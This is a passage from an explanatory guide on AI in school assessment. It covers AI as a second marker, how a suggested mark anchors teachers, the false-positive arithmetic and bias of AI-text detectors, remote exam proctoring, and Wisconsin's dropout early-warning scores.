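**AI as second marker.** Having the tool mark in parallel with a teacher takes more time than the teacher marking alone, but far less than the 300 minutes two teachers would need to mark everything. In English exams, the relevant comparison is with a single marker, because boards don't consider it feasible to double-mark every script.

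Some systems average the two marks without anyone looking at the work again. For the history essay, that would give (66 + 58) ÷ 2 = 62. No one has judged that the essay deserves 62, and a teacher who submitted it automatically would not be determining the mark as JCQ requires.

**AI as quality check.** Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Bauckham told MPs AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking. For example, an examiner's marks might be two points above the tool's in the morning and three points below by late afternoon. If the board assigned the scripts at random, the change suggests that she has become harsher, and a senior examiner can reread some of the later scripts.

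Even if the tool is always three points too harsh, it can still reveal a change in an examiner's marking, because the board is comparing her marks with her own earlier ones. Quality checking is the easiest use to justify because it doesn't require the tool's marks to be right.

**Only low-confidence essays go to a person.** This saves the most time, but it makes the AI the sole marker for 24 students, which appears to break Ofqual's rule. Language models' confidence figures are also often unreliable, so an essay that the tool misreads may never reach the teacher.

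Williamson also raises a fairness problem, because people and software in effect apply slightly different criteria to the same question. If a later check finds a wrong AI mark that nobody can explain, the board has to decide whether people must re-mark everything. Re-marking all thirty essays would more than cancel out the saving.

A school can also divide the work by criterion, with the tool marking spelling and grammar and the teacher marking the argument. The school then has to avoid rewarding the same quality twice, because a clearly written essay may earn marks for clarity from the tool and also seem better argued to the teacher.

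Using AI to draft comments may be a safer way to save time than using it to assign marks. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, considers an instructor who reads fifty essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each. At five minutes an essay, the reading takes 250 minutes, while writing the comments at 25 words a minute takes 400. If she instead spent two minutes on notes for each essay and one minute checking the software's draft, the comments would take 150 minutes. She would save over four hours and still read every essay and decide every mark.

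### The case for letting AI do more

The e-Assessment Association, a professional body that promotes technology in assessment, thinks the sector should now move from policy to practice. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, it argues that human markers get tired, mark inconsistently and gradually drift, and that the proper question is whether AI can improve the existing, imperfect process. It regards human oversight as essential but doesn't want it to become a reason for avoiding innovation.

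The association gives no figures for human error, but Ofqual does. In 2018 it estimated the chance that human marking, without AI, would give a student the "definitive" grade, meaning the one senior examiners' marking would have produced. The chance was 96% in a mathematics qualification but only 52% in one that combined English language and literature.

Williamson notes that automated essay marking is also well established in the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use, and in the TOEFL test of English. But most research on it covers pieces of about 300 words scored for writing quality, while a history essay also has to be historically accurate. Williamson expects AI to be more viable where similar tasks recur, because the cost of testing it is then easier to justify.

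As evidence that AI marking works, the association describes a project with over 91% agreement with benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses. People reviewed the responses in which the tool had low confidence. What 91% means depends on how often the two would have agreed by chance. A common measure that allows for this is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

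If the tool and the examiners each awarded the mark on a one-mark question to 85% of students, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of answers by chance alone, and 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.65. If each awarded the mark to half the students, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 91% would give a kappa of 0.82. Nobody can tell how impressive the project's result is without knowing the questions.

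A tool that makes smaller errors than examiners may still be less fair, because its errors are more likely to repeat. Suppose examiners' marks typically miss the right mark by six points, in a random direction, and the tool always marks one student four points too low. The tool is more accurate on a single essay. But if the student writes four essays and a different examiner marks each one, the examiners' errors partly cancel and the typical error in her average falls to 6 ÷ √4 = 3 points, while the tool's error stays at four.

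Williamson cites a related argument by Newton, that the public tolerates random error in exams better than bias because random error favours nobody. This is a good reason for exam boards to be cautious about giving one tool the work of thousands of examiners, but a weaker defence of human marking in schools, where one teacher may mark everything a student writes in a year and her prejudices will not cancel out.

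Bauckham also thinks that even technically perfect marking would fail if people didn't understand it or know who was responsible for mistakes. Students can now challenge a mark and ask for another human review. He told MPs that such appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). A board could make appeals easier by having a person mark the essay afresh, but it would then need enough experienced examiners, and fewer people would gain that experience if software did most of the marking.

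### Marking one essay from start to finish

The evidence favours using the tool as a second marker for work that counts towards a grade. In this example, the school uses judge-first order with a tolerance of five marks.

1. The teacher opens the history essay. The screen shows the essay and the mark scheme but not the tool's mark.
2. She reads the essay, decides that the 60–69 description fits best, and enters 66. She adds a short reason: "Sustained argument. Good evidence in sections one and three."
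3. The software locks her entry and compares it with the tool's 58. The gap is eight marks, so she gets an alert. It shows the 58 and points to a paragraph in section two, which claims that the treaty caused the war and cites nothing.
4. She rereads section two and agrees about the paragraph. She then goes back to the criteria and asks whether this fault moves the essay into the lower level. She concludes that it does not, because specific evidence supports most of the argument. But she had overlooked the fault, and it puts the essay lower within its level than she first thought.
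5. She enters 64 and writes: "Sections one and three support the argument with specific evidence, so the essay meets the 60–69 description. Section two gives no evidence that the treaty caused the war."
6. The student receives the mark, the reason and the teacher's name. If she appeals, another teacher marks the essay without seeing any of the earlier marks.

This takes about eight minutes. The teacher could also have kept her 66, or gone down to 59 if rereading had convinced her that the lower description fitted better. She shouldn't settle on 62 just because it lies halfway between the two numbers. If she can't decide, a colleague should mark the essay without seeing either mark.

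The tolerance determines how much extra work the tool creates. Assume that the differences between the teacher's marks and the tool's follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of four marks. The school can then expect these numbers of alerts:

| Tolerance | Share of essays with an alert | Alerts in thirty essays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 marks | 62% | 18 or 19 |
| 5 marks | 21% | 6 |
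| 8 marks | 5% | 1 or 2 |

With a tolerance of two, she would reread most essays because of ordinary differences in judgement, while a tolerance of eight would produce no alert for this essay, since the gap has to exceed the limit. The school should also send an alert whenever the two marks fall on different sides of a grade boundary. Marks of 61 and 58 are only three apart but give the student different grades.

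Over time the teacher may learn to avoid alerts. If the tool usually marks lower than she does, and every gap between their marks takes up three minutes of her time, she may start to mark more harshly without noticing. She then gets fewer alerts, which looks like better marking. To check, the school can have her re-mark a few essays from the start of the year and see whether her standard has moved towards the tool's.

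### The same essay with the suggestion first

Now the screen shows 58 as soon as the teacher opens the essay. She still reads every word.

She knows that 58 belongs to the 50–59 level, so she reads that description first and considers whether it fits the essay. The description mentions unsupported claims, and section two contains one. She decides that the level is right and the essay is near the top of it. She enters 59 and writes, "Clear argument, but section two asserts that the treaty caused the war without evidence."

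The student has lost a grade. If the teacher had given the suggestion the same weight as the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment, 0.44, her mark would have been

66 − 0.44 × (66 − 58) = 62.5

which is still above the boundary. A mark scheme with levels can make the pull stronger, because once she has chosen the lower level, nothing good in the essay can raise the mark above 59.

None of the usual checks would catch this. She read all the work and determined the mark, so she appears to have followed JCQ's rule, which does not specify when she may look at the tool's result. Her reason is accurate and specific. Her mark differs from the tool's by one, so she doesn't seem to have copied it, but the gap is too small to trigger an alert. The file doesn't record the 66, which would show that the suggestion changed the mark.

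A school that wants to show teachers the AI's suggested marks first should hide them for a random sample of essays and compare the marks teachers give with and without them. It could also plant errors in a test set, including suggested marks that put a good essay in the wrong level. Checking only whether teachers wrote sensible reasons would not show whether the suggestions had swayed their marks.

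### Feedback in the classroom

If the history essay is a practice draft, this procedure takes more time than the mark is worth. The teacher can let the tool comment directly on the draft without giving a mark. A comment might be that section two has no evidence about the treaty, followed by a question about what evidence would persuade a doubtful reader. If the comment is wrong, the student can ignore it or ask the teacher, and loses only a few minutes. The comments should be labelled as written by software, and the teacher shouldn't use them later to predict the student's grade.

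FE News also suggests AI for feedback when the stakes are low. But Bauckham warns that a teacher who uses AI may lose some of the understanding of her students that comes from reading their work. Copeland thinks the students lose too, because feedback is one of the main ways they benefit from an instructor's expertise. He also cites research in South Africa and South Korea in which students distrusted AI as a grader.

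The teacher would keep part of that contact by reading some of the drafts herself. If she reads six of the thirty each time, rotating through the class, she spends 30 minutes instead of 150, and every student gets her full attention once in five assignments. She should write her own comments on those six before reading the tool's. If she sees that the tool praised a confidently written paragraph that gets the treaty wrong, she can correct the mistake with the whole class the next day.

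## Acting on automated warnings about students

Some software warns staff that an essay looks AI-written, that a student behaved suspiciously in a remotely supervised exam, or that a student is likely to fail or drop out. Such a warning is a reason to look at the student's case, but it is not a finding, because the software has only matched the student to a pattern that many honest or successful students also fit.

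How sure staff need to be of a warning depends on what they do next. They need to be surer before accusing a student of cheating than before offering tutoring, because an unfounded accusation can lead to a student losing a qualification, while an unnecessary offer of tutoring wastes an hour. In 2025, students in England lost a whole GCSE or A level in 1,125 malpractice cases of all kinds, according to a letter Ofqual (2026) sent to exam boards in March.

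### How many flags hit honest students

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, and AI improperly wrote 100 of them. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest essays:

100 × 0.90 = 90 correct flags

900 × 0.02 = 18 wrong flags

Of the 108 flags, 18 hit innocent students, or 17%. A teacher who hears that the detector is wrong about only 2% of honest essays may think that a flagged student is 98% likely to be guilty. The true figure here is 83%, and it changes with the number of students who cheat:

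| Improper essays in 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 19.6 | 52% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 2% |

The last row is realistic in some settings. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied applications to an American master's programme that prohibited AI. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classed as mainly AI-written. But a teacher rarely knows the rate of AI use in her own class, so she can't tell which row applies to her.

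A student's risk of being wrongly accused also grows with each essay checked. If a student writes 40 honest essays during a degree, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of honest essays at random, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is 4%. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be random. A student whose style resembles AI text may set off the detector repeatedly, so a second flag is weaker confirmation than it seems.

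### What current detectors get wrong

The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag far less than 2% of texts that a person wrote alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages that well-known writers had published before 2022, and on passages it had AI models write, either from a simple prompt or in imitation of a particular author.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
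|---|---|---|---|
| Human text wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text missed, simple prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI text missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Even with no errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, and published authors don't write like students. Isley and colleagues ran detectors on real applicants' essays from before ChatGPT, which are a closer comparison. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, so the rates per essay were lower. The rates rose when the researchers also counted essays that the detectors labelled "mixed", so a school has to decide which labels it will treat as flags.

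Detectors that raise few false alarms can still miss a lot of AI-written text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of abstracts that AI had rewritten, depending on the field. A teacher who treats an unflagged essay as cleared may be making an error of omission.

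Free detectors can make far more errors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. A teacher who pastes an essay into the first free detector she finds does not know its error rate.

### Non-native and autistic writers

The best-known evidence of bias dates from 2023. As *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) recounts, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans'. The essays that all seven flagged had unusually predictable wording, which is common both in AI text and in the writing of people with a smaller English vocabulary.

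Newer results for commercial detectors are more reassuring. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites later research in which carefully developed detectors were not biased against non-native writers. However, the applicants in the Isley study were applying to a competitive master's programme, and they probably write better English than many students who are still learning it.

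Free AI detectors remain a risk for non-native English writers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 100% of the manuscripts. When human editors improved the English without changing the arguments, one detector's false alarm rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% and another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study shows how much the detectors respond to style, but it does not measure bias because it had no native writers for comparison. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) did compare groups, using four open-source detectors. The detector with the largest gap classified 77% of English learners' own essays as human, compared with 85% of other students' essays.

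There is less evidence about autistic writers. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) found that a detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums on Reddit and 1.5% from general ones. The detector dates from 2019, and the researchers could not confirm who was autistic, so the result is only a reason to test newer tools. A school can run its own test with essays students wrote under supervision, including essays by English learners.

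### What a correct flag leaves open

Even when a detector correctly identifies AI-shaped wording, the student may have done nothing wrong. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model polish 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the unpolished originals from the earlier period. If an assignment lets students use AI to improve their English, detectors will flag many who follow the rules.

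The researchers then ran the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to evade detectors, and about 4% or fewer were still flagged. A student who openly uses AI to polish her own argument may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it. These were scientific abstracts, and the polishing went further than correcting grammar, so the rates for student essays may differ.

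A second detector may not settle the matter. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different results for 118 of 1,000 news articles. Even when two detectors agree, both results come from the same text, so a teacher who counts them as separate evidence makes the same mistake as the radiologists who counted one shadow twice.

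Teachers' suspicions are even less reliable. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely 100 essays were to be AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time. They also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether AI had written them. A teacher could do the same when marking, and a student who loses marks because of an unspoken suspicion can't respond to it. The teacher should either raise the suspicion openly or keep it from affecting the mark.

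### Investigating a suspected essay

In April 2026 Ofqual advised exam boards dealing with suspected AI misuse to use detection tools as "sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants" and to consider the risk of both false positives and false negatives (*Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment*, 2026). It also recommended telling students clearly which uses of AI are acceptable and having them sign a declaration before the assessment confirming that they understand. The advice adds no new rules and does not set out how to question a student or who should decide.

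A dispute at Central Methodist University in Missouri shows why those details matter. According to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, Moira Olmsted received a zero for an assignment after a detector flagged it. She replied that she is autistic and writes in a formulaic way. The grade was changed, but her teacher warned her that another flag would be treated like plagiarism. She was penalized before she could explain. Even after the grade was changed, the warning left her worse off than her classmates, because if her natural style set off the detector once, it could easily do so again.

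A fairer procedure would go like this:

1. The teacher checks what the assignment allowed. If it permitted help with language, a flag for AI wording does not suggest misconduct.
2. She looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the detector, such as invented sources, or a version history in which 900 words appear at once. She also considers innocent explanations, since the student may have pasted in text from another document.
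3. She tells the student what the concern is and gives him time to find his notes and drafts. They then talk about the essay before anyone reaches a conclusion. She might ask why he began with the treaty, or where he found a particular figure. A nervous student may answer badly, so he can bring someone with him and add a written reply.
4. A colleague who did not make the accusation decides the case. She reads the essay, the drafts and the student's account, and writes down a provisional view before she sees the detector's result.
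5. The student receives specific reasons in writing, such as "Three of your sources do not exist, and you could not say where you found them." He can dispute them in an appeal to someone who has not been involved.

The school should record these steps, including the detector's version, because companies update detectors without notice. If the school clears the student, it should make sure the flag doesn't count against him later.

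Drafts can greatly change how likely it is that a flagged student cheated. In the earlier example with few improper essays, the detector flags about 18 improper essays and 20 honest ones. Suppose 80% of honest students can show a history of the essay developing gradually, and 10% of those who cheated can. Among flagged students with such a history, 16 are honest and about two are not. Among those without one, four are honest and about 16 are not. A flagged student with no drafts is therefore more likely to have cheated, but one in five of these students is innocent, which is far too many to punish on that basis.

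### Flags in remotely supervised exams

Remote supervision software monitors students through their webcams and flags behaviour such as looking away from the screen. Published error rates are much harder to find for these tools than for writing detectors, but a long exam leaves many chances for false alarms. If the software wrongly flags an honest student in 0.5% of minutes, and the errors are random, the chance of at least one flag in a two-hour exam is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰, or 45%.

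The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026), written for teachers and school leaders, say that EU law allows a school to track where students look during an online exam, for example to detect unauthorised material. The AI Act prohibits the same software if it also infers emotions such as anxiety. The Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them.

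Even lawful tracking records only where a student looked. She may have looked away to think, or because a younger brother came into the room. The software should let her finish the exam and save the clip for a person to watch afterwards. That person should watch the moments before and after the flagged one, as well as randomly chosen clips of students the software did not flag. If 30 of 100 such clips show similar glances, the glance is weak evidence of cheating.

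The school needs other evidence, such as a visible phone or an answer copied from a website, before it accuses anyone. It should then follow the same steps as for a suspected essay, and let the student see the clip before she has to explain it.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

When staff are warned that a student may drop out, they can still prevent it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, attendance, family income and race. It estimated the student's chance of finishing high school on time and labeled the student low, moderate or high risk. The state recommended that schools look first at the high-risk students.

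*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with data on about 215,000 eighth-graders. The labels ranked students fairly well. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and just under 70% of high-risk students. A teacher who read the high-risk label as "will drop out" would therefore be wrong about most of the students who had it.

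The system also ranked some groups unfairly. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, it predicted around 35% for White students and closer to 60% for other students. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have put White students ahead of others at equal risk.

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to find out whether the label helped. The system labeled a student high-risk when the student's score, plus a margin of error, fell below 78.5 out of 100. Students just above that cutoff were labeled moderate-risk but were otherwise almost the same as those just below it. If the two groups graduated at different rates, the label was the likely cause.

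The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate covers only students near the cutoff for the label. The system might have helped more if schools had known how to use it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received.

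Other evidence is also modest. In a trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the systems also reduced course failure, although Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the share of students with low grade averages.

### Whether schools need individual scores

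Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed to score individual students. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as spending and average test scores. They used each model to pick the 11% of students at highest risk from a test group of about 40,000. Of the students picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the simpler one.

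The full model found future dropouts better, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that this would barely affect how many students a school could help. If tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points, giving it to 1,000 students produces about 50 more graduates, whether their chance started at 61% or 68%. The simpler method needs no personal data and can also guide spending on things that help a whole school, such as smaller classes. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

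This argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups. If it works best for students in the most trouble, the full model's extra accuracy matters more. The simpler method also misses struggling students in successful schools, since everyone in the same environment gets the same score. Those schools may have more staff time for these students, but someone still has to notice that they need help. The result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, so the researchers warn against applying it to places with a different social make-up.

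Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. Its Department of Public Instruction told districts it was pausing the system to explore tools that better met the needs of staff and students.

### Offering help without fixing the student's path

A risk label can harm a student by lowering what staff expect of him. Suppose a counsellor sees "high risk" beside a new student's name and puts him in an easier maths class. When he misses homework, his teacher takes it as confirmation of the label, although she would have asked another student what was wrong. Two years later he hasn't taken the maths he needs for college, and the label seems to have been right.

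The Wisconsin results suggest that this was not the label's main effect. For students near the line, the confidence interval makes an average loss of more than about 2 points unlikely. But the label could still have harmed some students while helping others more. Students may also object to being labelled, whatever the effect on graduation. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin describe their shock at learning in high school that the system existed and that race was one of the factors it used.

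Staff can reduce the harm from wrong warnings by using them only to offer help. If 1,000 students have a high-risk label and 700 of them would graduate anyway, offering all of them tutoring wastes some tutors' time, but moving all of them to easier courses would hold back the 700. The label is enough evidence to offer a student tutoring. A decision to move him to an easier course should depend on his current work and a conversation with him.

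The department called a score "a starting point for inquiry" on its page about the *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. Along with the overall score, the department showed separate risk levels for attendance, discipline, changes of school and test results. These are more useful to a counsellor than the overall score because they give her something specific to ask about, such as why a student missed 22 days last year. She might learn that he takes his sister to school and misses his own bus, and then arrange a later start or a different route.

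She should tell him which facts prompted the conversation and let him correct them. His teachers need to know about the bus but don't need to see the label. The school should delete the label after a set time, such as a term, so that he isn't still labeled "high risk" after his attendance recovers. Staff should also look out for students without a warning. The department cautioned that a blank score meant only that there was too little data, which can happen to a student who has just moved to the state and may need help more than most.

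If a school helps a flagged student and the help works, the student graduates and the prediction that they would drop out turns out to be wrong. The school therefore can't judge its warnings by counting how many flagged students dropped out. It has to record what help it offered each student and compare the results with those of similar students who received no offer.
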